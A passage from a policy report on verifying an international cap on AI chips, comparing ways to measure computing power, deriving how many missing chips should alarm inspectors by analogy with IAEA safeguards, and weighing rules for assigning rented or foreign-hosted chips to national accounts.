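| Country B | 35,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 39,000 | 46,000 |
| Both | 55,000 | 44,000 | 44,000 | 72,000 | 79,000 |

Country A has three times as much computing capacity as Country B when measured by arithmetic speed, but less when measured by bandwidth or memory. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doesn't change the comparison, because all five chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. In the combined index with equal weights, A has 33,000 and B has 19,000. B moves ahead only if arithmetic gets less than about 11 percent of the weight.

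The H20 causes most of the difference, and China has imported many of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts these imports at almost $18 billion and counts them as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 1.5 million chips. Measured by memory bandwidth, they would count as about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, eight times Epoch AI's figure.

Published comparisons of countries mostly measure arithmetic performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for instance, gives the United States about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China 15 percent. A bandwidth unit would make China's stock look larger. American negotiators might therefore prefer it for a cap that applied equally to both countries, and Chinese negotiators might prefer it for a freeze at existing levels.

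### Why training and inference need different weights

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. When serving a single user, an H20 can read through these weights 57 times a second and an H100 48 times. Each pass also takes about 140 billion operations, two per weight, which is far fewer than either chip can do in that time. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster, despite its slower arithmetic.

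When a chip serves many users together, each reading of the weights serves all of them, but the amount of arithmetic grows with every user. By the same figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295. Long conversations complicate this, because the chip must also store and read a record of each one. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens for each reading of the weights, so arithmetic speed is the limit, and the H100 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

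A treaty that covers only large training runs could therefore justify an arithmetic unit. But developers increasingly train models on text that the models generate while attempting tasks, and Dean and Larsen classify that generation as inference. H20s can do this part of the work well. They could also run many AI agents doing research, and an arithmetic unit would understate that capacity.

No single weight suits all inference either. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance of arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity that AI agents need varies substantially with the model and the task, such as chatting or operating a computer. The least bad solution may be two caps, one on total TPP and one on total memory bandwidth. Each would be easy to calculate, and the parties would not have to agree on a weight, though they would have to negotiate two numbers instead of one.

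### What the ratings leave out

All these totals ignore how chips are connected. A fleet of 30,000 H100s has the same total whether the chips share one fast network or sit in 2,000 unconnected buildings, though training a model across them would be much harder in the second case. US export rules define an "interconnect bandwidth" for each chip, the combined two-way speed of all its connections outside its own package, but this measures only what the chip can support. The owner may have used slower cables, or may add faster ones later. Recording connections site by site is therefore better than building them into a national unit.

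Peak ratings also overstate what chips achieve. Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, report that well-optimized jobs typically use 35 to 50 percent of a chip's peak operation rate, and others as little as 10 to 20 percent. They add that the same chips can yield quite different capabilities depending on how an operator sets them up. Nvidia, for example, has designed systems in which one group of GPUs handles the arithmetic-heavy part of inference and another the memory-heavy part. Shafiq and Biewer would therefore model each type of chip separately instead of using one measure for all of them. That makes sense for forecasting, but a legal cap needs a number that two hostile parties can each calculate with the same result. Peak ratings meet this requirement better than achieved performance, which changes with every software update and which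 an operator can lower on the day of a test.

### Designing chips around the unit

Chip designers have already adapted to legal thresholds. The US export rules of October 2022 covered a chip only if both its arithmetic and its connections to other chips were fast. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections. In October 2023 the government dropped the test for connection speed and relied on TPP and on TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia then released the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400, and more memory bandwidth than the H100. Nvidia complied with the law both times, and treaty drafters should expect chip designers to respond the same way.

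The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a memory limit in January 2026. Exports to China qualify for case-by-case review only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Most AI chips use DRAM, which sits beside the processor, but some newer designs instead build a faster kind of memory, SRAM, into the processor itself. Shafiq and Biewer give the example of Groq's LPU, which can move 150 terabytes of data per second and has no high-bandwidth DRAM. If a bandwidth total counted only DRAM, the LPU would score zero, and a geometric index would then rate the whole chip at zero, however fast it does arithmetic. A treaty could avoid this by defining bandwidth to include every kind of memory.

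Another defense is to count each chip by its highest rating. That works for a cluster threshold, which aims to leave nothing dangerous unmonitored. It would be harder to get countries to accept this method for a national cap. Country B would be counted as having more computing power than Country A despite having a third of Country A's arithmetic capacity, and could fairly complain that the unit credited it with training power it didn't have.

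Makers could also understate a chip's ratings, or use firmware to hold back performance that an owner might later unlock. The January rule requires an independent laboratory to confirm the specifications of every shipment, and lets it test a representative sample. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. An agreement could copy most of these rules, but not the requirement that the laboratory have its headquarters in the United States, which China is unlikely to accept for tests on its own chips. Each side would probably want to test samples itself.

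New number formats cause a related problem. The B200 can do 4-bit arithmetic at 9,000 TFLOP/s, but the H100 has no hardware for 4-bit formats and gains nothing from them. If developers can use such formats for most of their work, a B200 is worth about 4.5 H100s instead of 2.3. TPP doesn't reflect this difference, since the B200 scores 36,000 at 16, 8 or 4 bits. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that unrestricted exports of the H200 would cut America's computing advantage over China to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending on Chinese demand and how far developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic.

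The MIRI draft's cluster limit has a gap of this kind. Seven B200s come to 15.9 H100-equivalents and 1,260 gigabytes of memory, just under both of the draft's thresholds. In FP16 they would take about two years, as 16 H100s would, to perform the number of operations at which the draft bans training. In a 4-bit format they could perform that many in about six months.

### Tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty

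Diplomats faced a similar problem in 1922, when the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Ships differed in guns, armor, speed and range, so the powers needed a common unit to add them up. They chose displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

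Navies had measured displacement with different loads on board, so the treaty defined a "standard displacement": the ship complete, crewed and armed for war, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Even with a physical weight, the choice of what to count favored some parties. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to carry enough to cross oceans.

Tonnage was also a poor measure of fighting power, so the treaty added limits for each ship, including a maximum of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns for new battleships. Designers tried to get more out of each ton. Britain's *Nelson* and *Rodney*, for example, carried all their main guns forward of the bridge, which shortened the part of the hull that needed heavy armor. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit the total, and the powers competed to build cruisers at the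 maximum until a 1930 treaty capped the total too. Limiting the size of each chip cluster but not the number of clusters could have the same effect.

The signatories had to tell one another the displacement and main dimensions of each new capital ship, but had no right to inspect it. The British learned by luck that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the permitted 10,000 tons, when it put into Gibraltar in 1936 for repairs after an explosion. Chip inspectors could deliberately measure a sample of chips, although testing a chip's peak speed in a laboratory takes more expertise than weighing a ship.

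### Who may change the conversion ratios

Article XXI of the naval treaty also called for a conference after eight years to consider changes that "technical and scientific developments" might require. Eight years would be far too long for chips because makers introduce new models and formats so often.

In the MIRI draft, a technical body proposes changes to the definitions, and the United States and China can each veto them. In an emergency, its director-general can immediately change some rules for thirty days, including the size of a monitored cluster and the limits on training. The definition of the H100-equivalent is not listed among those rules. Either country could therefore block a new ratio that made its own stock look larger, even if engineers on both sides agreed with it.

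Revising ratios for chips already in service would be especially contentious, because a revision could put a country over its cap even if it had acquired no new chips. The parties could reduce the conflict by fixing a chip's ratio when it first enters the accounts and applying new formulas only to later models. But the accounts would become less accurate over time if software made the older chips more useful than their ratios implied. The parties could also agree on the formula in advance and leave the technical body only to measure each new model and enter the results into the formula.

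Either method needs detailed records. The H100 and H200 have the same operation rate and TPP, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141. Nvidia's financial reports combine sales of the two, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split before it can total the memory bandwidth of chips shipped. A chip's ratings also depend on the system it is installed in. For example, a B200 in Nvidia's GB200 system has an operation rate about 10 percent higher than one sold separately. If each state declared its chips by exact model and configuration, inspectors could recalculate every national total under a new unit without counting the chips again.

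## Deciding how many missing chips matter

Once the parties agree on a unit, they have to decide how large a gap in the accounts should worry them. A state with a million chips will lose track of some through clerical errors, theft and misrouted shipments. If inspectors treated every missing chip as evidence of cheating, they would spend most of their time on paperwork mistakes. But a large enough gap could mean that a state has set aside the chips for a forbidden training run. The IAEA has the same problem with uranium and plutonium, and handles it by defining a "significant quantity" of each material and a deadline for detecting its loss.

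### Significant quantities and deadlines in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The figures allow for material lost in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who says the term is commonly understood to mean about enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

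The deadlines depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts if everything else were ready. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Its 2001 glossary sets matching "timeliness goals" for detecting a loss: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for those that have, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may allow itself longer in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities because, as Baker explains, diverted material is less dangerous if the state has no secret plant to take it to.

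Inspectors use these figures to decide how many items they must check to have a set chance of noticing a loss. The 2001 glossary defines a "high" chance as 90 percent and a "low" chance as 20 percent. A discrepancy of one significant quantity or more counts as a possible anomaly, and the agency has not fully met its inspection goal until it resolves the discrepancy. Smaller discrepancies still need an explanation.

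Critics have long considered the quantities too high. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, Cochran and Paine (1995) of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, noted that the Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. By their estimate, the same design with 3 kilograms would still have yielded 1,000 tons, and American weapon designers got about that yield from 1 to 2 kilograms in 1951. They proposed cutting the quantities about eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of uranium-235. They also argued that a significant quantity should be well below the amount needed for one bomb, because a state can take material from several places.

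An IAEA spokesman conceded in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high. The spokesman said that member states set them and that lowering them could easily double the cost of inspections, then $68 million a year. The head of the safeguards department defended the figures in a letter to Cochran and Paine, writing that repeated reviews, which took cost into account, had found too little reason to change them. The letter added that inspections had some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. That is true, but inspectors are less likely to detect a smaller diversion, and the significant quantity determines how hard they look. The figures are still in force, though slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) call them "overly generous".

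Cochran and Paine's example of a small fuel plant shows why a lower limit would cost more. The plant handles 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, and about 15 kilograms a year stick in its machinery, where the operator can measure them only to within 10 percent. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kilograms, close to the present limit. With a limit of 1 kilogram, the IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year.

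The deadlines have problems too. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) notes that a one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need to shape the metal into bomb parts, so inspectors could meet their goal and still arrive too late. Yet even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The designers of a chip agreement should therefore plan around how long it takes to stop a violation, which is longer than it takes to detect one.

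### From a training limit to a number of chips

A bomb needs a certain mass of plutonium however long the builder takes. A training run needs a certain number of operations, which a few chips can perform slowly or many chips quickly. The significant quantity for chips therefore depends on how long a cheater has before the others find out:

Chips needed = forbidden FLOP ÷ (chip's rate × utilization × time before detection)

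Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real job achieves. Including it in the calculation accounts for unused computing capacity, just as the nuclear figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors would discover missing chips within 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, it would complete about 6.2 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 16,000 H100s. These chips would cost about $500 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

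The table repeats the calculation for other limits and detection times. Its last column is for Nvidia's newer B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast.

| Forbidden run | H100s, 30 days | H100s, 90 days | H100s, one year | B200s, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 487,000 | 162,000 | 40,000 | 71,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 49,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 7,100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4,900 | 1,600 | 400 | 710 |
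| 10^24 FLOP | 490 | 160 | 40 | 71 |

How many missing chips matter depends mostly on the training limit. Under the MIRI draft, which bans training above 10^24 FLOP, 160 missing H100s could be enough for a serious violation. Under the plans of Miotti and Aguirre, which ban it above 10^27 FLOP, the equivalent number is 160,000. Negotiators who set a low limit therefore also commit their inspectors to finding very small gaps in the inventory.

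Detection time is the factor that inspectors control. If they count chips every 90 days, a cheater can remove some the day after a count and have almost the full 90 days to use them. If the other parties then need 60 days to argue about the missing chips and act, the cheater has almost 150 days and needs only about 9,700 H100s for the 10^26 run. Chips left out of the baseline declaration are worse, because no later count would show that they are missing. A state that could run such chips undisturbed for two years would need only 2,000 for the same run.

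Utilization is harder to know in advance. At 50 percent utilization, the number of chips needed to complete the 10^26 run in 90 days falls to 13,000, and at 20 percent it rises to 32,000. Cochran and Paine wanted the nuclear quantities set for a technically advanced cheater. The same caution applies to chips, because a state that can hide thousands of them can probably also hire engineers who know how to use them.

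Newer chips reduce the number of chips needed for a run, but not the computing capacity. Converted to H100-equivalents by 8-bit rate, the B200 column matches the 90-day column for H100s. A significant quantity stated in H100-equivalents would therefore not need revising each time a faster chip came out, though it would if developers moved to a new number format. In 4-bit arithmetic, for example, about 3,600 B200s could finish the 10^26 run in 90 days.

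An agreement could also copy the IAEA's practice of checking material more often the closer it is to use. Chips already installed in a data center could start a forbidden run within hours. Boxed chips first need a building, power and network cables, while unpackaged dies have to go through another factory.

### The MIRI limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues used similar arithmetic to derive the MIRI draft's cluster limit, but they fixed the number of chips and calculated the time. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach the draft's threshold for monitoring training, 10^22 FLOP, in 7.3 days and its threshold for banning training, 10^24 FLOP, in two years. At 40 percent utilization, the times are 9 days and two and a half years.

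The figures are right, but they don't cover the draft's stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models. The owner of an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s could download an existing model and, at 50 percent utilization, train it past that limit in 73 days. Inspectors would have no right to make routine visits. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would lengthen the time to about five months.

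The limit starts at 16 H100s for two practical reasons. Very few individuals own that many, so the rule would leave hobbyists alone, and a lower limit would make searching for clusters harder.

The cluster limit determines what owners must declare, but not how many missing chips across a whole country should worry inspectors. At 50 percent utilization, 130 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days. That many chips would fill about eight clusters of the largest exempt size, so under the MIRI draft the significant quantity for a country would have to be far closer to the limit for one cluster than to 16,000.

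### A fixed number or a percentage of the stock

Expressing the tolerance as a percentage can make it sound stricter to negotiators than it is. A tolerance of 1 percent would allow 202,000 missing chips out of the 20.2 million in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. If each were only as fast as an H100, the missing chips could complete twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time within 90 days.

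A percentage tolerance also allows more missing chips as the stock grows. Li reported Epoch AI figures showing that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. The significant quantity shrinks as algorithms improve. The computation needed for a given capability falls an estimated threefold each year, and from this Scher and colleagues conclude that the cluster size worth monitoring falls at the same rate. The next table applies both trends to a state that starts with 1 million H100-equivalents and a 1 percent tolerance.

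| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, H100-equivalents | 1 million | 2.6 million | 6.8 million |
| 1 percent tolerance | 10,000 | 26,000 | 68,000 |
| Significant quantity | 16,000 | 5,400 | 1,800 |
| Significant quantity as a share of stock | 1.6 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.03 percent |

The tolerance starts safely below one significant quantity, but two years later it covers 37 of them. An agreement would probably slow both trends by capping production and restricting research. If it slowed neither, a percentage that looked safe at signing would be useless within a year.

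The IAEA has not changed its significant quantities as the amount of material under safeguards has grown. The Nuclear Policy 101 slides give the total for plutonium and highly enriched uranium as 20 tonnes in 1984 and 420 tonnes in 2019. If all 420 tonnes were plutonium, a 1 percent tolerance would be 4.2 tonnes, or 525 significant quantities.

The best argument for a percentage is that ordinary errors grow with the stock, so a fixed limit becomes harder to meet. Cochran found this at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel and typically can't explain differences of 0.5 to 1 percent of what they handle. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1 percent of it plutonium, would have unexplained differences of 4 to 8 kilograms a year. A commercial plant can be ten times as large, and Cochran concludes that a state could divert a significant quantity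 from one in about a month without detection. Chip accounts could have the same problem. If 0.2 percent of the entries for 10 million chips were wrong, the errors would affect 20,000 chips, more than the significant quantity for a 10^26 run.

But Scher and colleagues' point about the world's stock also applies when comparing states, because the danger from a hidden training run doesn't depend on how many chips its owner has declared elsewhere. Under a 1 percent rule, a state with 10 million chips could lose 100,000 without having to explain the loss, while China, with the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to it, could lose only 11,200. A fixed limit would allow both states the same number of missing chips, so the state with more chips would have to keep more accurate records.

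A percentage makes more sense if the agreement caps each side's total stock to preserve a balance between them. Exceeding the cap by 1 percent then shifts the balance by about 1 percent, whatever the size of the stock. If the parties instead fear a particular forbidden run, they need a fixed number of H100-equivalents, with a schedule for lowering it.

### Violations that need fewer chips

A schedule based on average progress could still fail if a single invention brought a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed for a given result 7.2-fold, which equals about two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention would lower the 16,000-chip figure to about 2,300, perhaps before anyone outside the laboratory knew of it. The emergency powers in the MIRI draft would help only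 after the director-general learned of the invention.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the limit below which a measure stops working. They expect the search for hidden facilities to stop working first as the computation needed for a violation falls, because small sites are far more numerous and look like ordinary buildings. Monitoring of known chips is less affected, since inspectors watch each chip whatever the limit. Below some size, inspectors may still notice that chips are missing but have little hope of finding them.

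Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a large one. It also has no total at which the violation is complete, so detection time drops out of the formula:

Chips needed = copies × tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (chip's rate × utilization)

A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token. Ten thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, would need 7 × 10^16 operations per second. About 350 H100s would be enough, even at 10 percent of their peak rate. A model ten times as large would need about 3,500. If the parties mainly fear thousands of AI agents doing secret research with an existing model, a significant quantity of 16,000 chips is much too high.

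Experiments on new algorithms can need even less computing power. Scher cites research finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. No national account covering millions of chips could reliably reveal a gap that small, so the parties would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and the other methods Scher lists to detect such experiments.

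The 160 chips that matter under the MIRI training ban would be hard to find, since they are only about one in 7,000 of the chips attributed to China. Inspectors might be able to count chips that precisely at declared sites, where every chip has a serial number. This is much less plausible for wafers in a factory or for chips sold years before the agreement.

Negotiators therefore have to say which violation the accounts should reveal. They could set one significant quantity for large training runs and a lower one for running forbidden models, and report how any gap compares with both. They should derive these figures before estimating the cost of inspections. Then, if they can only afford inspections that detect a higher number of missing chips, they can say which violations they have given up on detecting, which the IAEA's member states never did clearly.

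### Small gaps that add up

An inspector can't tell from a national tolerance how many missing chips to accept at a single site. Baker requires inspectors to confirm that there are not many hidden chips and not many altered ones, and notes that "many" should mean a lower number in each part than in the whole, because the accepted errors could otherwise add up to too much.

Suppose a state has 200 data centers, and the agreement tolerates 100 missing chips at each. The state could lose 20,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 run, without any site exceeding its limit. Dividing a national allowance of 16,000 equally would limit each site to 80, but would leave nothing for factories, shipments, warehouses and scrapping plants, where chips can also disappear. If the parties reserved half the allowance for those, each data center could lose only 40. Honest miscounts would partly cancel out across sites,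 but a state that was deliberately removing chips would be short at all of them.

Chips in exempt clusters should count toward the same budget. Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to remain once the parties have cataloged the larger clusters. If they are wrong, about a thousand undeclared clusters of 16 H100s would hold enough chips for the 10^26 run. The owners would not break any rule until they moved the chips together or linked them.

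Gaps can also accumulate over time. The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity within one accounting period. Chips remain useful for several years, so a state that lost 4,000 H100-equivalents a year could assemble 16,000 in four years while staying well within an annual limit. Inspectors would need to keep a running total of missing chips and subtract only those the state later found or proved destroyed.

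States could also pool their losses. If two allies each had a tolerance of 16,000 chips, each could secretly send 9,000 to a shared site, for a total of 18,000. To rule this out among ten parties, negotiators would have to divide the 16,000 among them, which would give each party 1,600 if the shares were equal. A state with few chips could easily meet this limit, but a state with 10 million would have to account for all but about one chip in 6,000.

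## Assigning each chip to a national account

Inspectors can call a chip missing only if some state had to account for it, and when chips cross borders it may be unclear which state that is. Suppose an American company designs 10,000 AI chips and a factory in Taiwan makes them. A Singaporean company buys the chips, installs them in a data center in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. If each government leaves the reporting to another, all 10,000 chips go unreported even though no one hid them. If several governments report them, the world total is too high, and the surplus could mask a real shortage elsewhere.

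Inspectors can check the accounts against the sales records of the American designer and the Taiwanese factory, but neither still has the chips. The chips could therefore be assigned to Malaysia, Singapore or China.

### Four rules for one shipment

An agreement could assign the chips by territory, ownership, operational control or end user.

| Rule | Who reports the chips | Who can grant access | What goes wrong |
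|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia | Malaysia | China's account omits computing power that a Chinese company uses |
| Ownership | Singapore | Malaysia for the site, Singapore for purchase records | If the owner has a foreign parent, two states may report the chips, or neither |
| Operational control | The state of whichever company runs the chips | Malaysia for the site, the operator's state for its logs | Several companies may share control |
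| End user | China | Malaysia for the site, China for the developer's offices | Idle chips have no user, and shared chips have several |

Malaysia controls access to the chips on its territory whichever rule the parties choose. The territory rule is the only one under which the state that reports the chips is also the one that can let inspectors in to count them. Double-counting is also unlikely, because a chip is in only one place at a time. However, a Chinese developer could rent any number of chips abroad without adding to China's total.

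Ownership is easy to document but easy to change, because a company can sell its chips on paper without moving them. Operational control is harder to assign because several companies may share it. One company may run the building and be able to cut the power, while another runs the cloud software and decides who can log in. A customer who rents whole servers decides what runs on them. In the example, these companies could be Malaysian, Singaporean and Chinese.

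The end-user rule addresses the parties' fears most directly, since it shows who benefits from the computing power. But users can change by the hour, so a chip that served customers in four countries in one day could appear in four accounts.

The worst errors occur when countries use different rules. If Malaysia reports only chips that Malaysian companies own, and Singapore reports only chips on its own soil, neither country reports 10,000 chips that a Singaporean company owns in Malaysia.

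### How nuclear and climate accounts choose

Under the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. These categories overlap, so a plant that one state runs in another could fall under both states' agreements. The overlap does little harm in nuclear safeguards, because the agreements require states to accept inspection and don't cap how much material each may hold. Under a chip cap, an overlap would count the same chip against two states' limits.

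Greenhouse gas inventories, which countries compile to report their emissions, mainly cover emissions within each country's territory. The United Nations' climate science panel restated this rule in a recent decision and explicitly included offshore areas under a country's jurisdiction (IPCC, 2025). *Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater et al., 2019) explains that shared concepts like this help prevent double-counting and omissions.

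They also describe an exception for road fuel. If a driver buys fuel in one country and burns it in another, the emissions count toward the total of the country where the fuel was sold, because sales statistics are widely available and usually much more accurate. The same reasoning favors assigning chips by location rather than by use, since an inspector can check where a chip is more easily than who has been using it.

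The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is less definite because it makes each party responsible for chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" without defining jurisdiction. The natural reading assigns the example's chips to Malaysia. However, states also claim jurisdiction over their own companies abroad for some purposes, so Singapore might have to report the chips too. The draft also requires each party to stop any entity within its jurisdiction from exceeding the training limits. Whether China must police a Chinese developer's work in Malaysia therefore also depends on what jurisdiction means.

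The draft doesn't require its register of clusters to name each cluster's owner or customer. This matters less for the training ban, because inspectors can monitor a cluster without deciding which country's total it counts toward. It would matter a great deal for national caps, or for a tolerance that limits how many chips each state may lose.

### How much computing crosses borders

Chinese companies already rent enough foreign computing power for the choice of rule to matter. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026) describes the main cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly had remote access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000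 Nvidia B200 chips. American law allowed all of this at the time.

Tan notes that INF Tech's chips were enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. But if they perform like B200s and run at 40 percent of peak speed, they could reach the MIRI draft's strict limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them nine months. Tencent's 15,000 B200s equal about 34,000 H100s, twice as many as it would take to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. Under a territory rule, none of these rented chips would appear in China's account.

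American companies have chips abroad too, although published figures mostly report spending rather than the number of chips. Tan reports that the largest US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If half of that went on chips at the 2025 price of an H100, it would buy roughly 340,000 chips.

The plans for the Gulf are larger. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), the United Arab Emirates agreed with Washington in May 2025 on plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A parallel deal with Saudi Arabia included over $80 billion in cross-border AI investments. One year of the Emirati imports would equal almost half the number of chips that Epoch AI attributes to China. A territory rule would assign all the imported chips to the Emirati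 account, while an ownership rule would assign any owned by American cloud companies to the American account.

Negotiators will notice which rule favors their country. China could argue that chips in Abu Dhabi should count as American if an American company owns them and can run them from Seattle, and the United States could argue that chips in Indonesia should count as Chinese if a Shanghai company has reserved them for years. Assigning chips by territory would rule out both arguments, which may make that rule easier for both sides to accept.

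### The American rule on rented chips

The US Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

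The department has now narrowed that position. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center providing a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

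Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at a total TPP of 12 million. That is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s, counted at one data center or across several that operate as a unit. INF Tech's reported access would be about seven times the threshold. The rule also covers a data center that takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

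Two other provisions depend on where the chips are and who owns them. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because the department sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. To apply the whole rule to the 10,000 chips in the example, an exporter would have to establish that the host country is Malaysia, the owner is Singaporean and the user is Chinese, which are the same three facts a treaty's accounts would need.

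The rule is good evidence that a major government thinks it can attribute rented computing power, but it was about two weeks old in early December and did not yet show that the attribution works. Its license requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and Tan had warned in May that customers can hide behind shell companies, mask their internet addresses and spread work across several clusters. A developer that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers would have 7,000 without crossing the threshold at any of them.

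The rule also targets data centers overseas. Tan predicted that restricting only those would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States, where the department has limited powers because a sale to an American company at home is not an export. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. An inventory would have to count the chips running these systems, since an owner could later put them to another use.

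### A ledger with three columns

An agreement can choose one rule for the cap, and its ledger can still record the host, owner and user of every batch of chips. Here is a hypothetical world with five batches, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Batch | Size | Host | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | United States | United States | United States |
| B | 40,000 | UAE | United States | United States |
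| C | 5,000 | United States | United States | China |
| D | 100,000 | China | China | China |
| E | 10,000 | Malaysia | Singapore | China |

Adding up each column gives three sets of national totals.

| State | As host | As owner | As user |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 305,000 | 345,000 | 340,000 |
| China | 100,000 | 100,000 | 115,000 |
| UAE | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
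| Singapore | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| World | 455,000 | 455,000 | 455,000 |

The world total must be the same in every column. If each state could pick the column that made its own stock smallest, the reports would add up to 405,000, and no state would report batches B and E. If each state had to report every chip it hosted, owned or used, the reports would add up to 520,000.

The host column is the best basis for a cap because it is the easiest to inspect and shows which chips a government would still have if the agreement collapsed. China could not bring batch E home, and Malaysia could cut power to it in minutes. But a developer might already have trained a forbidden model on those chips and copied the weights out, so a host-based cap does not replace limits on training.

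A host-based cap lets China use 15,000 more chips than its own total shows. This is less of a loophole if Malaysia has a cap too, because every chip it rents to a Chinese developer counts toward that cap and leaves less room for Malaysian companies. The loophole is serious if hosts have generous caps they can't fill. The user column would at least show the other parties how much computing power China was renting, and they could apply the training limits to the developer wherever it worked.

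Cross-checking compares what different states report about the same chips. Suppose Malaysia reports 10,000 chips in batch E, but the Singaporean owner's books list 12,000 in Malaysia. The extra 2,000 may be in a warehouse or at an undeclared site. Inspectors would know which company to question and which country to search, which they could not learn from a gap in a world total. When nuclear material moves, the IAEA similarly compares the quantity the sender states with the quantity the receiver measures.

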